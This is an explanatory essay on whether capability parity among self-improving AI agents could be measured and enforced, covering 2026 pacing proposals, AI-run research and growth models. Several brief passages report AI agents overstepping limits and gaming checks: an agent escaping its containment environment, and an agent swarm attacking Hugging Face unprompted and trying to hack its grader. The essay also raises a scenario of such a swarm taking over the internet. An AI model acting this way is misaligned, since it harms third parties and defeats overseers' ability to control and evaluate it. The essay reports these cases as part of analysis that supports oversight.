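# Could capability parity among self-improving agents be verified and enforced?

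## The question and the argument it rests on

Capability parity is a proposed arrangement among advanced AI systems, or among people with artificially enhanced minds, in which no member becomes far more capable than the others. An agent's capability is what it can do across many tasks when it tries, with the tools and computing power it has. Parity holds when the most capable agent exceeds the least capable by no more than an agreed ratio.

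Capability parity draws interest because AI systems now do some of the research that produces better AI systems, and a system that is ahead might use its lead to get further ahead. Supporters of parity hope that many agents could go on improving themselves safely if all of them kept to a shared limit. The limit might be a cap, which sets a maximum level of capability, or a speed limit, which sets a maximum rate of capability growth. An agreement on either would achieve little unless the parties could check whether the others were keeping to it and act against those that weren't.

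### Agents, models and training

An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal by acting, looking at the result and acting again. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a typical case from inside the company in *When AI builds itself*. A routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text about the incident, access to the computers and little else. Claude worked through the running jobs, tried one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag behind the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. It did in about two hours what would normally be two to three days of work.

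An agent is built around a model, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts what comes next in a text, and a training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the numbers to make later predictions slightly better. Post-training then turns the model into a useful agent. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug, and the training program strengthens the tendencies that led to success.

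Both stages use compute, or computing power, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations. Running a finished model also takes compute, and a developer with more of it can run more copies or let each copy work longer on a problem. Two developers with identical models may therefore differ a good deal in capability.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research. In one essay, Anthropic reserved the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor without human help, and said nobody had reached that point yet. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, uses it more broadly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), for a process that he says is already starting to happen across the industry. The broader sense is more useful for judging parity, because a bargain over growth would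 have to work both while people are still involved in the research and afterwards.

### How much AI research AI now does

Agents do best where someone else has fixed the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 managed roughly a threefold speed-up, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview managed about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. (The company cautions that none of these figures is a real-world training speed-up.)

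Deciding what to try next is harder for models. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers was about to make a wrong choice, and asked models what they would do instead. A Claude model acting as judge, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

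In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee it and how they allocate their compute. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic made the first of these measurements. Staff drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 task types. Claude investigated how the company carries out each type, and a separate Claude model then rated each type on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

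By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It led or collaborated in more than 90% of the work and ran none of it fully autonomously. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters story published by KSL, gives a slightly different starting point of 1% in March and adds that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. The exact percentage deserves some caution because Anthropic was measuring itself and used its own model as the rater, but a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is harder to attribute to the method.

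Outside evidence points the same way. The evaluation group METR had deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the gain.

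Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration at about that point. The threshold is progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company has already crossed it.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes a similar stage. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide whether to scale a system up or pause it. All of this evidence is public because companies chose to release it or to give outsiders access. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 study from CSET, a research centre at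 Georgetown University, called such releases patchy and warned that an "intelligence explosion" might be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance.

### Why people want parity

If research speed depends on capability, the leading agent may get so far ahead that nobody else can stop it. Parity would remove that danger, since an agent only a little stronger than each of its many rivals cannot easily overpower them all. Foresight Institute's *mind children* traces the hope for parity to the roboticist Hans Moravec's book of the same name. It imagines a great diversity of minds, all more powerful than ordinary humans, that compete under civil rules and hold one another to account.

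David Brin, an astrophysicist and novelist, turned that picture into a proposal in a 2023 essay for WIRED, "Give Every AI a Soul—or Else". He thinks most experts assume one of three futures: a few companies and governments go on owning the powerful AIs, AIs spread everywhere like an invasive species, or they merge into a single ruler. He expects all three to end badly. He proposes instead making AIs separate individuals, each with an identity that others can check, and having them catch each other's faults, including those humans would miss.

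*Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), which Brin posted on his blog that July, lists what this would take. The most capable AIs need incentives to become individuals, because rivalry is impossible among the departments of one corporation or the parts of one blob. They also need rewards for exposing rivals, perhaps memory, processing power or access to physical resources. An AI that has grown large while behaving well should earn the right to reproduce by splitting into smaller entities "of appropriate size to keep competing fairly".

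That last provision, which Brin himself calls tricky, is a parity rule. AIs can check each other only while they are close enough in ability to understand what the others are doing, so the scheme needs some way to reduce the power of the strongest. He restated the idea a year later in a magazine collection, Brin, Hanson and Godwin's *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?* (2024), using lawyers as his example of clever predators whom society already sets against each other. His case is mostly historical. He argues that markets, democracy, science, courts and sport all restrain powerful people through regulated rivalry, imperfectly but better than anything else has. He grants that some AIs will try to cheat, and he agreed with a reader who told him that competitive games need rules and referees, but he doesn't specify who the referee would be. He trusts the AIs to see the benefits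 of fair competition and to find better ways of maintaining it.

Developers have a more immediate motive. A company that slows down to make its systems safer loses ground to those that do not. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, and the company says the pause came at "a real competitive cost", as Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A limit that bound every developer would spare cautious companies that disadvantage. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause for a time if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

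Another concern is human control. In July 2026 an open letter asked the US government to back an international effort to pace automated AI development, and warned that capability could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) cites a count of 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. According to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), by the end of November Amodei was calling for a speed limit, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman were calling for limits on how far AI may exceed people. Altman and Brockman worry about AI surpassing humans, whereas Brin worries about one AI surpassing another. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as the reason for limits, and also says competition helps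 prevent a concentration of power.

### Why others do not want it

Limiting AI's capability also limits its benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. He still favours slowing down, but if his estimate is right, each year of delay means deaths that AI could have prevented. In the collection by Brin and colleagues, Zach Weissmueller, a producer at Reason magazine, compares AI regulation to the regulation of nuclear power. Between 1967 and 1979, 48 American reactors went from groundbreaking to producing power. The next two started from scratch, at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, took almost 17 years and more than $28 billion. Weissmueller blames extremely risk-averse regulation and expects broad AI rules to do similar damage.

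He also expects such rules to favour very large companies, because only they can reliably comply. This worry is especially strong for parity, because a limit imposed when some parties are already ahead may simply fix their order and leave the leaders with their chips, customers and data. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead in AI. That will reassure his investors and many people in Washington, but a company in third place or the Chinese government is more likely to see it as a reason to refuse.

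Anyone who refuses to sign, or who signs and then cheats, gains from everyone else's restraint. Anthropic concedes that a slowdown could leave the world less safe if it merely let the least cautious developers catch up. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, its ingredients have many innocent uses, and whoever carries on while the others pause might take the lead. The company therefore thinks a meaningful pause would need several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, since one company stopping alone would mostly change who is in front.

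### The argument in six premises

Supporters of parity rarely set out their reasoning step by step. Put in its strongest form, the argument runs as follows.

1. There is some quantity such that, if agents are equal in it or nearly so, the parties get what they wanted parity for.
2. Small differences in that quantity stay small long enough for the other parties to correct them.
3. Evaluators can measure the quantity across very different agents, including agents that would prefer a false result.
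4. Inspectors can find breaches of the bargain, including breaches that the offender hides.
5. Each party does better by keeping the bargain than by breaking it.
6. Someone can punish or reverse a breach in time, and can do so without becoming the dominant power that the parties feared in the first place.

If all six are true, many agents can keep improving themselves under a shared limit, and none ends up ruling the rest.

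The argument needs every one of them. Without the first, the parties could match each other perfectly on the agreed number while one of them gained the power to dominate in a way the number did not capture. Without the third, nobody would know whether parity held, and inspectors would have no baseline for detecting cheating. The fifth does not quite follow from the fourth and the sixth. Parties who expect detection and punishment have a reason to comply, but if the prize for winning is large enough, a party might accept a high chance of punishment for a small chance at the prize.

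The second, fourth and sixth premises also have to be true together, of the same agents at the same pace of progress, because all three depend on timing. The response lag, which is the time from the start of a breach to effective action against it, includes the time it takes to detect the breach. How long a lag the parties can tolerate depends on how fast a small lead grows. An inspectorate that needs a year to find a violation may be good enough if leads grow slowly, but it is useless if a lead can become decisive in a month, however honest and thorough its staff are.

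## What exactly would be equal

The first premise requires a quantity in which agents can be equal, and equality in that quantity has to serve the parties' reasons for wanting parity. Brin wanted rivals strong enough to hold one another to account, and Altman and Brockman want people to stay in control. But an agreement has to specify something that someone can count, score or forbid, and there are at least five candidates.

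### Five things a scheme could fix

The simplest thing to equalize is inputs. Under a compute quota, each developer could use the same number of operations a year to build AI. Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, though he thinks they would be fairly easy to game. Equal quotas also would not produce equal capability, since a developer with better training methods gets more out of every operation.

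A common cap would instead apply to the finished systems. Caps were a main topic in October 2026 at The Curve, a yearly Berkeley conference for AI executives, officials and non-profits. Newton (2026), in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, noticed an "emerging push" there to limit how smart a language model can be. A common limit on the speed of improvement would let everyone keep growing.

A scheme could also require equal test scores, within some tolerance. Evaluators would give every system the same tests, and a developer whose system scored too far above the others would have to wait for them to catch up. This is probably what most people imagine when they hear "parity".

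The last candidate is equal power to affect others. An agent's power depends on its skill, but also on its money, its allies, the machines it controls and how hard those machines are to attack. Of the five candidates, equal power is the closest to what the parties care about, but it is by far the hardest to write into a rule.

### Parity and a bounded lead

Parity puts a limit on a ratio:

highest capability ÷ lowest capability ≤ 1 + d

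Here d is the tolerance the parties have agreed on. If d is 0.1 and the weakest agent scores 100, the strongest may score at most 110. This assumes a scale on which "10% more capable" is meaningful. The limit depends heavily on which agent counts as the weakest. If a newcomer joins at 50, the leader at 110 is in breach without having done anything, so a parity agreement also needs a rule about membership.

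A bounded lead is normally a weaker condition than parity. It holds as long as the other agents together could restrain whichever one is ahead. If one agent's capability is 300 and nine others are at 100 each, the ratio of 3 breaks any reasonable parity rule, but the nine may well be able to restrain the one if they act together.

A cap produces parity only among agents that reach it. Suppose the cap is 100 and three agents have capabilities of 100, 90 and 40. All three comply, but the strongest is 2.5 times as capable as the weakest. The weakest could catch up while the leader stays at the cap, but a shortage of chips or money could keep it at 40 indefinitely.

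A speed limit does even less to equalise agents. If two agents score 200 and 100 points and both grow by the permitted 20% a year, after one year they reach 240 and 120. The ratio is still 2, and the gap has widened from 100 points to 120. The limit is only a ceiling, so a laggard that grows by less than 20% falls even further behind a leader that grows by the full 20%, though both comply.

### Copies, running time and uneven skills

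These definitions are harder to apply when the agents are software, because software can be copied. Suppose one developer runs a single agent and another runs a thousand copies of an equally good one. Each copy gets the same score as the single agent, so a test of individual agents would show parity. But the second developer can search a thousand computer networks for weaknesses at once. The two developers are clearly unequal, although the second won't be a thousand times better at tasks whose steps must be done in order.

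In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) writes that a few organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, already use thousands of agents at once to improve their own processes.

A compute quota would restrict the copies if it covered running models as well as developing them, but many input limits would not restrict them. Leicht describes proposals to shift compute from improving AI to inference, which means running finished models for users, and mentions that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested this for Meta. That looks like restraint if the models are answering customers' questions, but if they are doing AI research, the chips are still being used to improve AI. An inspector would therefore have to know what the agents were working on as well as where the chips were.

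Two copies of the same model can also differ in capability if one works a hundred times longer on each task. The extra time may not help with a quick factual question, but it may determine whether the model can complete a hard proof or find a software flaw. A cap on the trained model doesn't limit this difference, because both copies are the same model. A tester can make scores comparable by giving every system the same running time, but the scores then measure capability only at that running time. A developer that privately runs its own copy for much longer has a more capable agent than the one that was tested.

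Averages can hide a dangerous difference too. Suppose evaluators score two agents in five fields, one of which is breaking into computers. The first agent scores 60 in every field. The second scores 50 in four fields and 100 in intrusion, so its average is also 60. The two are at parity overall, but the second might be able to shut down the first or steal its model. A scheme could set a separate tolerance for each dangerous skill, but that would mean running many more tests and arguing at length over which skills to include.

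Agents can also act as a group. In the incident that helped persuade Amodei to call for slower progress, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without being asked to. He writes that they behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", with some sacrificing themselves for the group's success, and that they tried to hack the system grading them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. A rule that compared the agents one by one would have rated them equal and missed the danger. Such coordination is also a problem for Brin's scheme, in which equal AIs are supposed to be rivals. Copies of one model share their training and may share their aims, so many copies may provide no check on one another.

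### Whose capability counts

Most of these cases depend on what the parties are comparing. The model is the easiest unit to test, but parity between models is also the easiest to get around, because a developer can run more copies or run them for longer. The developer is a better unit, since it owns or rents the chips and decides how many agents to run. An agent's capability includes what its computing power lets it do, so a developer and all its agents would count as one large agent. That would settle the case of the thousand copies, but evaluators would then have to assess an entire company.

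Many people who want coordination between countries do not want equal capabilities. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks the United States to cooperate with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls", which restrict China's access to advanced chips. He says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. A country-level scheme on those terms would deliberately preserve a capability gap.

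OpenAI's statements come closest to using the person as the unit. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) raises the possibility that a few will hold power in the future, and OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* calls a future in which power is "broadly distributed" safer. Giving everyone the same assistant would be one way to spread power, but it would not require parity among AIs, since a single model could serve the whole world. The company that ran the model would then be far more powerful than any of its users.

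### What the 2026 proposals would fix

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. In the first, companies admit outside inspectors, called embedded evaluators, with access like an employee's. In the second, frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". He notes that some forms of this would be legally difficult without government support. In the third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment research now could greatly reduce the risk.

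The November sequel turned this into an outline for a federal law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five principles, which would bind only companies at or near the frontier. Companies would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. The government or licensed outsiders would test models and could block training as well as release. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The other two principles are a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and capability thresholds that would stop a company from training or deploying a model without matching gains in safety and security.

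Amodei aims the speed limit at what he calls "full RSI", in which models build their own successors "without any human intervention and understanding". He considers this dangerous and possible in the near future. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes his proposal for a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. During that period, a company could not use a markedly stronger new model "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models".

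Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting immediately on the next generation. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants the companies to stop altogether, finds this almost absurd. He reckons that if six generations separate take-off from the loss of human control, the pauses add up to 6 × 14 = 84 days. On the same assumptions, the pauses in the legal version would total between 360 and 540 days.

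He generously assumes in his calculation that nothing else improves during the wait. The ban covers only the new model, so the previous one could continue the research. The rule also sets a minimum time between generations but doesn't limit how much each generation may improve. With a 60-day wait, a developer could produce at most six generations a year. Capability would grow by about 77% in the year if each generation were 10% more capable than the last, and 64-fold if each were twice as capable. The waiting period alone would not catch such a jump, though Amodei's capability thresholds might.

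The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supports the waiting period but would start the 60 days only when the developer releases the model to the public, according to AdamYedidia (2026), *Dwarkesh on public model release*. He argues that a company that does not trust its safeguards enough to release a model should not let that model build its successor. The condition would also narrow the gap between what developers have and what everyone else can use. Of these proposals, it comes closest to requiring equality, but it would equalise only access to the model, and the developer would still have more chips to run it on.

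Altman and Brockman's November essay for OpenAI proposes limiting superintelligence "relative to people", though they still consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The essay suggests perplexity as the measure but gives no number for the first limit and doesn't say who would enforce one. In an earlier statement, *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI said that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, and admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for that.

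| Proposal | What it would fix | Gap it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 2026 | Safety standards and a rate of progress | Any lead that exists at the start |
| Amodei, November 2026: waiting period | Minimum time between self-built generations | Larger gains per generation for some developers |
| Amodei, November 2026: thresholds | A cap that rises with safety | A lead for whoever satisfies the testers first |
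| Patel, in AdamYedidia's account | Public access before self-improvement | More compute for some users than others |
| Altman and Brockman, for OpenAI | A rising cap relative to people | Any gap between AIs below the cap |

None of these proposals requires parity among AIs. If the cap were five times human ability, an AI at five times and another at 1.2 times would both comply, though the first would be more than four times as capable as the second. Thresholds might even widen gaps if each developer could cross one as soon as its own safeguards passed, while its rivals waited for theirs to pass.

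Amodei also has a reason to want his own company in front. He argues that good safety practices spread faster when the leading company adopts them, although he grants that companies further back can also spread them to some extent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that if a company can set a good example from second or joint first place, it has less excuse for racing to be first.

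### Equal ability and balanced power

Even a perfect parity scheme might equalise agents' abilities when what matters is how much they can do to people or to each other. Evaluators test agents in controlled conditions, with tools that the evaluators supply. Once deployed, one of two equally able agents may be planning menus while the other runs a country's electricity grid. The second could affect far more people, even if both had the same score on every test.

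The safe value of d also depends on the balance between attack and defence, which changes with technology. If breaking into a network were much easier than protecting one, any of ten exactly equal agents could ruin any other, and whoever struck first might win. If defence were much easier, an agent three times as capable as its neighbours might be unable to hurt them. A value that was safe when the parties signed could therefore become dangerous after one discovery in computer security.

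Supporters can reply that they never needed equality, only a limit on the leader's advantage. They want AIs to check one another so that none can dominate, and that takes a coalition able to restrain the leader, even if every member is weaker. This seems largely right. Such a limit removes the need to hold every agent to the level of the slowest, and it makes small measurement errors much less important. Neither the limit nor parity would work where attack is so easy that even equal agents cannot restrain one another.

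The reply depends on the others being able to combine their strength, and their combined strength is not simply the sum of their scores. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played an online game against tens of thousands of people, who voted on each move. He won, but they gave him a very hard game. Nine agents at 100 might do better against one at 300, particularly if the work divides easily, but they would have to notice the danger, trust one another and act before the leader dealt with them one at a time. A coalition that could restrain the leader might also be able to rule everyone else.

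Something like a bounded lead may already exist among AI companies without any agreement. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", which is why Amodei calls a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model very substantial. According to Parekh, Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months.

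These leads are measured in time, and the capability gap they represent depends on the pace of progress. If capability grows by 5% a month, a company three months ahead is about 16% more capable than its rival. If it grows by 10% a month, the company is about 33% more capable. If progress sped up at every company, they could lose parity even while staying the same number of months apart.

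## Whether a small lead stays small

The second premise requires small differences in capability to stay small. Whether they do depends on how an agent's current capability affects its rate of improvement. If stronger agents improve at a faster percentage rate than weaker ones, a small lead widens even if no one cheats, and if they improve at a slower percentage rate, it shrinks.

### A law of growth

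One equation covers both possibilities:

dC/dt = k C^p

Here C is an agent's capability, t is time in years, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent p determines how much being capable helps an agent become more capable. The percentage growth rate is k C^(p − 1), so it rises with capability when p is above 1 and falls when p is below 1. When p is exactly 1, growth is exponential. For any other p, the solution is:

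C(t)^(1 − p) = C(0)^(1 − p) + (1 − p) k t

Suppose two agents start with capabilities of 1.0 and 1.1, with k = 1 per year. If p is 0.5, the square root of capability rises by 0.5 a year. After ten years the weaker agent reaches 36 and the stronger one 36.6, a ratio of about 1.02. If p is 1, both grow by the same percentage and the ratio stays at 1.1. If p is 1.5, they reach 4 and 4.9 after one year, and 100 and 350 after 1.8 years.

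| p | Ratio at the start | After 1 year | After 1.8 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 1.5 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 3.50 | No value |

The last cell is empty because with p = 1.5 the stronger agent's capability becomes infinite after about 1.9 years. Real capability can't become infinite, so some limit that the equation omits, such as the supply of chips, would have to slow growth before then. The ratio might already be very large by the time it does.

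In all three cases, both agents follow the same curve, so the weaker one always reaches each level about five weeks after the stronger one. When p is 1.5, this lag eventually puts the weaker agent at 100 when the stronger one is at 350.

The example also gives both agents the same k, which favours parity. A developer with more chips or better researchers would have a higher k. If the stronger agent's k were 1.1 and the weaker agent's 1.0, then with p = 1 the ratio would reach about 3 after ten years. With p = 0.5 it would approach 1.21, however close the agents were at the start. Even with this slower growth, a long-run ratio of 1.1 would require the two values of k to be within about 5% of each other.

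### Whether ideas get harder to find too fast

Economists who study research have a way of estimating p. They use one number, l, for the returns to research effort. If l is 1, twice the effort produces twice the rate of progress. It is usually lower because people working in parallel duplicate one another's work, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls it the "stepping-on-toes" parameter. A second number, b, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology improves. A simplified version of the formula in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines the two, with a as a constant:

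growth rate of technology = a × (research effort)^l × (technology)^(−b)

While people do the research, effort grows slowly and b drags progress down. Once AI does all of it, research effort grows along with AI's capability. Putting C in place of both effort and technology gives a growth rate proportional to C^(l − b), and therefore:

p = 1 + l − b

Whenever l is greater than b, p is above 1. Researchers usually express this comparison as a ratio, r = l/b, and growth accelerates if r is above 1.

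Eth and Davidson argued from historical evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025) that the feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Chan, Winter and colleagues report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 1.5 years.

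The value of p implied by these values of r depends on l. If l is 1, p is between about 1.17 and 1.47. If l is 0.5, p is between about 1.08 and 1.24. With p = 1.17 and the same k as before, a lead of 1.1 would grow only to about 1.15 after 1.8 years, compared with 3.5 when p is 1.5. Leads therefore widen when r is above 1, but they may widen slowly enough for other parties to respond. Chan and colleagues stress that the estimates rest on limited data and simplified models.

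All of this concerns a future in which AI does the whole job. For the present, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates p, the percentage increase in technology's rate of improvement when its level rises by 1% and outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stay fixed. In older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, p is well below 1. Recursive self-improvement raises it in AI research.

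Cunningham and colleagues measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain since coding agents arrived has been 9% per point. If that is right, p is still below 1, and a small lead between developers with equal resources should shrink. But they think the gain per point has been rising, and their estimate relies on companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers.

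p might also exceed 1 for a while and then fall as some input ran short. Even a short period above 1 could leave a lasting increase in the lead. If p were 1.5 for one year and 1 from then on, the two agents in the example would remain at a ratio of 1.22 indefinitely.

### Experiments, people and waiting

The main argument against rapid acceleration is that research requires testing ideas as well as thinking of them, and testing AI methods takes a lot of compute. A million automated researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

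How serious this is depends on whether more thought can make up for fewer experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to measure that with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at full scale, but researchers can already extrapolate from some very small ones, and automated researchers might learn to do it better.

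METR's October assessment of Anthropic found progress running at about twice its earlier pace. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, who co-wrote the 2025 paper with Eth, discusses this finding in a November post, *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). He argues that extra AI labour could not have doubled the pace if compute were already a severe bottleneck, so the finding counts against the strongest bottleneck views. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, which he always considered the more plausible version. He concludes that an acceleration after full automation "could go either way", but even without one, he expects automated research to make progress two to three times as fast.

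Tasks that only people can do may also hold progress back. If people had to do a tenth of the work in every project, even infinitely fast AI could make research at most ten times faster. For this reason, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes making AI cheaper, which supplies more of the research labour that AI can already provide, from making it more capable, which reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. A developer whose AI took over one of the last human tasks a few months before its rivals' did might pull away suddenly, even if its overall capability was only slightly higher.

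Training also takes time. Chan and colleagues put the longest runs at three months or more, though developers can avoid some of that wait by repeatedly improving a model that has already finished pretraining.

These brakes would lower p, which supports the second premise, but they would not necessarily make developers more equal. If compute limits everyone's research, the developer with the most chips can run the most experiments, which gives it a higher k in the equation. A lead in AI research also might not bring a lead in much else. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI improves quickly at the narrow skill of optimising AI but more slowly at the broader abilities that matter in the economy.

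### Catching up

In "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how much a mind gains by using its intelligence to become more intelligent. He thought human evolution was evidence that these gains don't diminish sharply, since human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees' but human achievements are far more than four times as great. The economist Robin Hanson, who had debated him in 2008, disagreed. He expected progress to come from many small improvements scattered across organisations that trade with and copy one another, so that no single project was likely to outgrow all the others.

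Yudkowsky was asking about p. Hanson's objection was largely about developers learning from each other, which the growth law leaves out because it treats each agent's improvement as independent of the others'. Developers read published research, and they hire each other's staff, who bring know-how that nobody wrote down. They can also query a rival's model and train their own on its answers. Sometimes learning that a method works is enough, because a company can then invest heavily in it without fear of a dead end.

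Followers also benefit from falling costs. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. A follower can therefore match an older frontier model for a small fraction of what its original developer spent.

A second equation represents catching up. Let x be the natural logarithm of the ratio between leader and laggard, g the leader's growth advantage, and c the rate at which laggards close the gap:

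dx/dt = g − c x

The wider the gap, the more there is to copy, so the gap settles at x = g/c. If g is 0.5 per year and c is 1 per year, x settles at 0.5, which is a ratio of e^0.5, or about 1.65. After one year, two agents that began at a ratio of 1.1 would reach 1.42, and two that began at 3 would fall to about 2.05.

Catching up can therefore limit a lead without keeping it small. To hold the ratio at 1.1 against the same growth advantage, laggards would need a catch-up rate c of about 5.2 per year, enough to halve the log gap every seven weeks if the leader stood still. Companies rarely copy each other that quickly, though an agreement might raise c by making leaders share what they know.

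The two equations also interact. When p is above 1, the leader's advantage is no longer a constant. For small gaps it is roughly (p − 1) × the growth rate × x, so the gap narrows only if:

c > (p − 1) × growth rate

In the worked example with p = 1.5, the growth rate is 1 per year when capability is 1, so a laggard needs a c above 0.5 to gain on the leader. That threshold rises to 1 when capability reaches 4, and to 5 when it reaches 100. A laggard with a c of 1 would gain on the leader for about a year and then fall further behind.

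Whether a small lead stays small depends on whether copying speeds up along with research. AI could read a rival's papers and reproduce its results very quickly. But hiring people, building data centres and negotiating for chips would probably not become ten times faster just because research did. Chan and colleagues list the spread of technology among the forces that could preserve checks on power, but also warn that a state might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

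### The accelerations so far

Capability growth has sped up at least once. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as over the previous two years. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and connected it with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

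The companies sped up at different times. The blogger nostalgebraist separates the index by developer in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024–present). OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, which put it in front. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, and since it had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either change, it caught up and took the lead. One company found a better method, another adopted something similar about a year later, and the order changed, as Hanson would have expected. This pattern also casts some doubt on METR's view that AI's own research explains most of Anthropic's recent gain, because Anthropic may have reached the same improvement later.

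Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 show a sharper change. They give the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, which measures how badly each model predicts unseen text, in this case code from OpenAI's own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. If one developer reached the new rate six months before another, it would open a gap equal to about three years of progress at the old rate.

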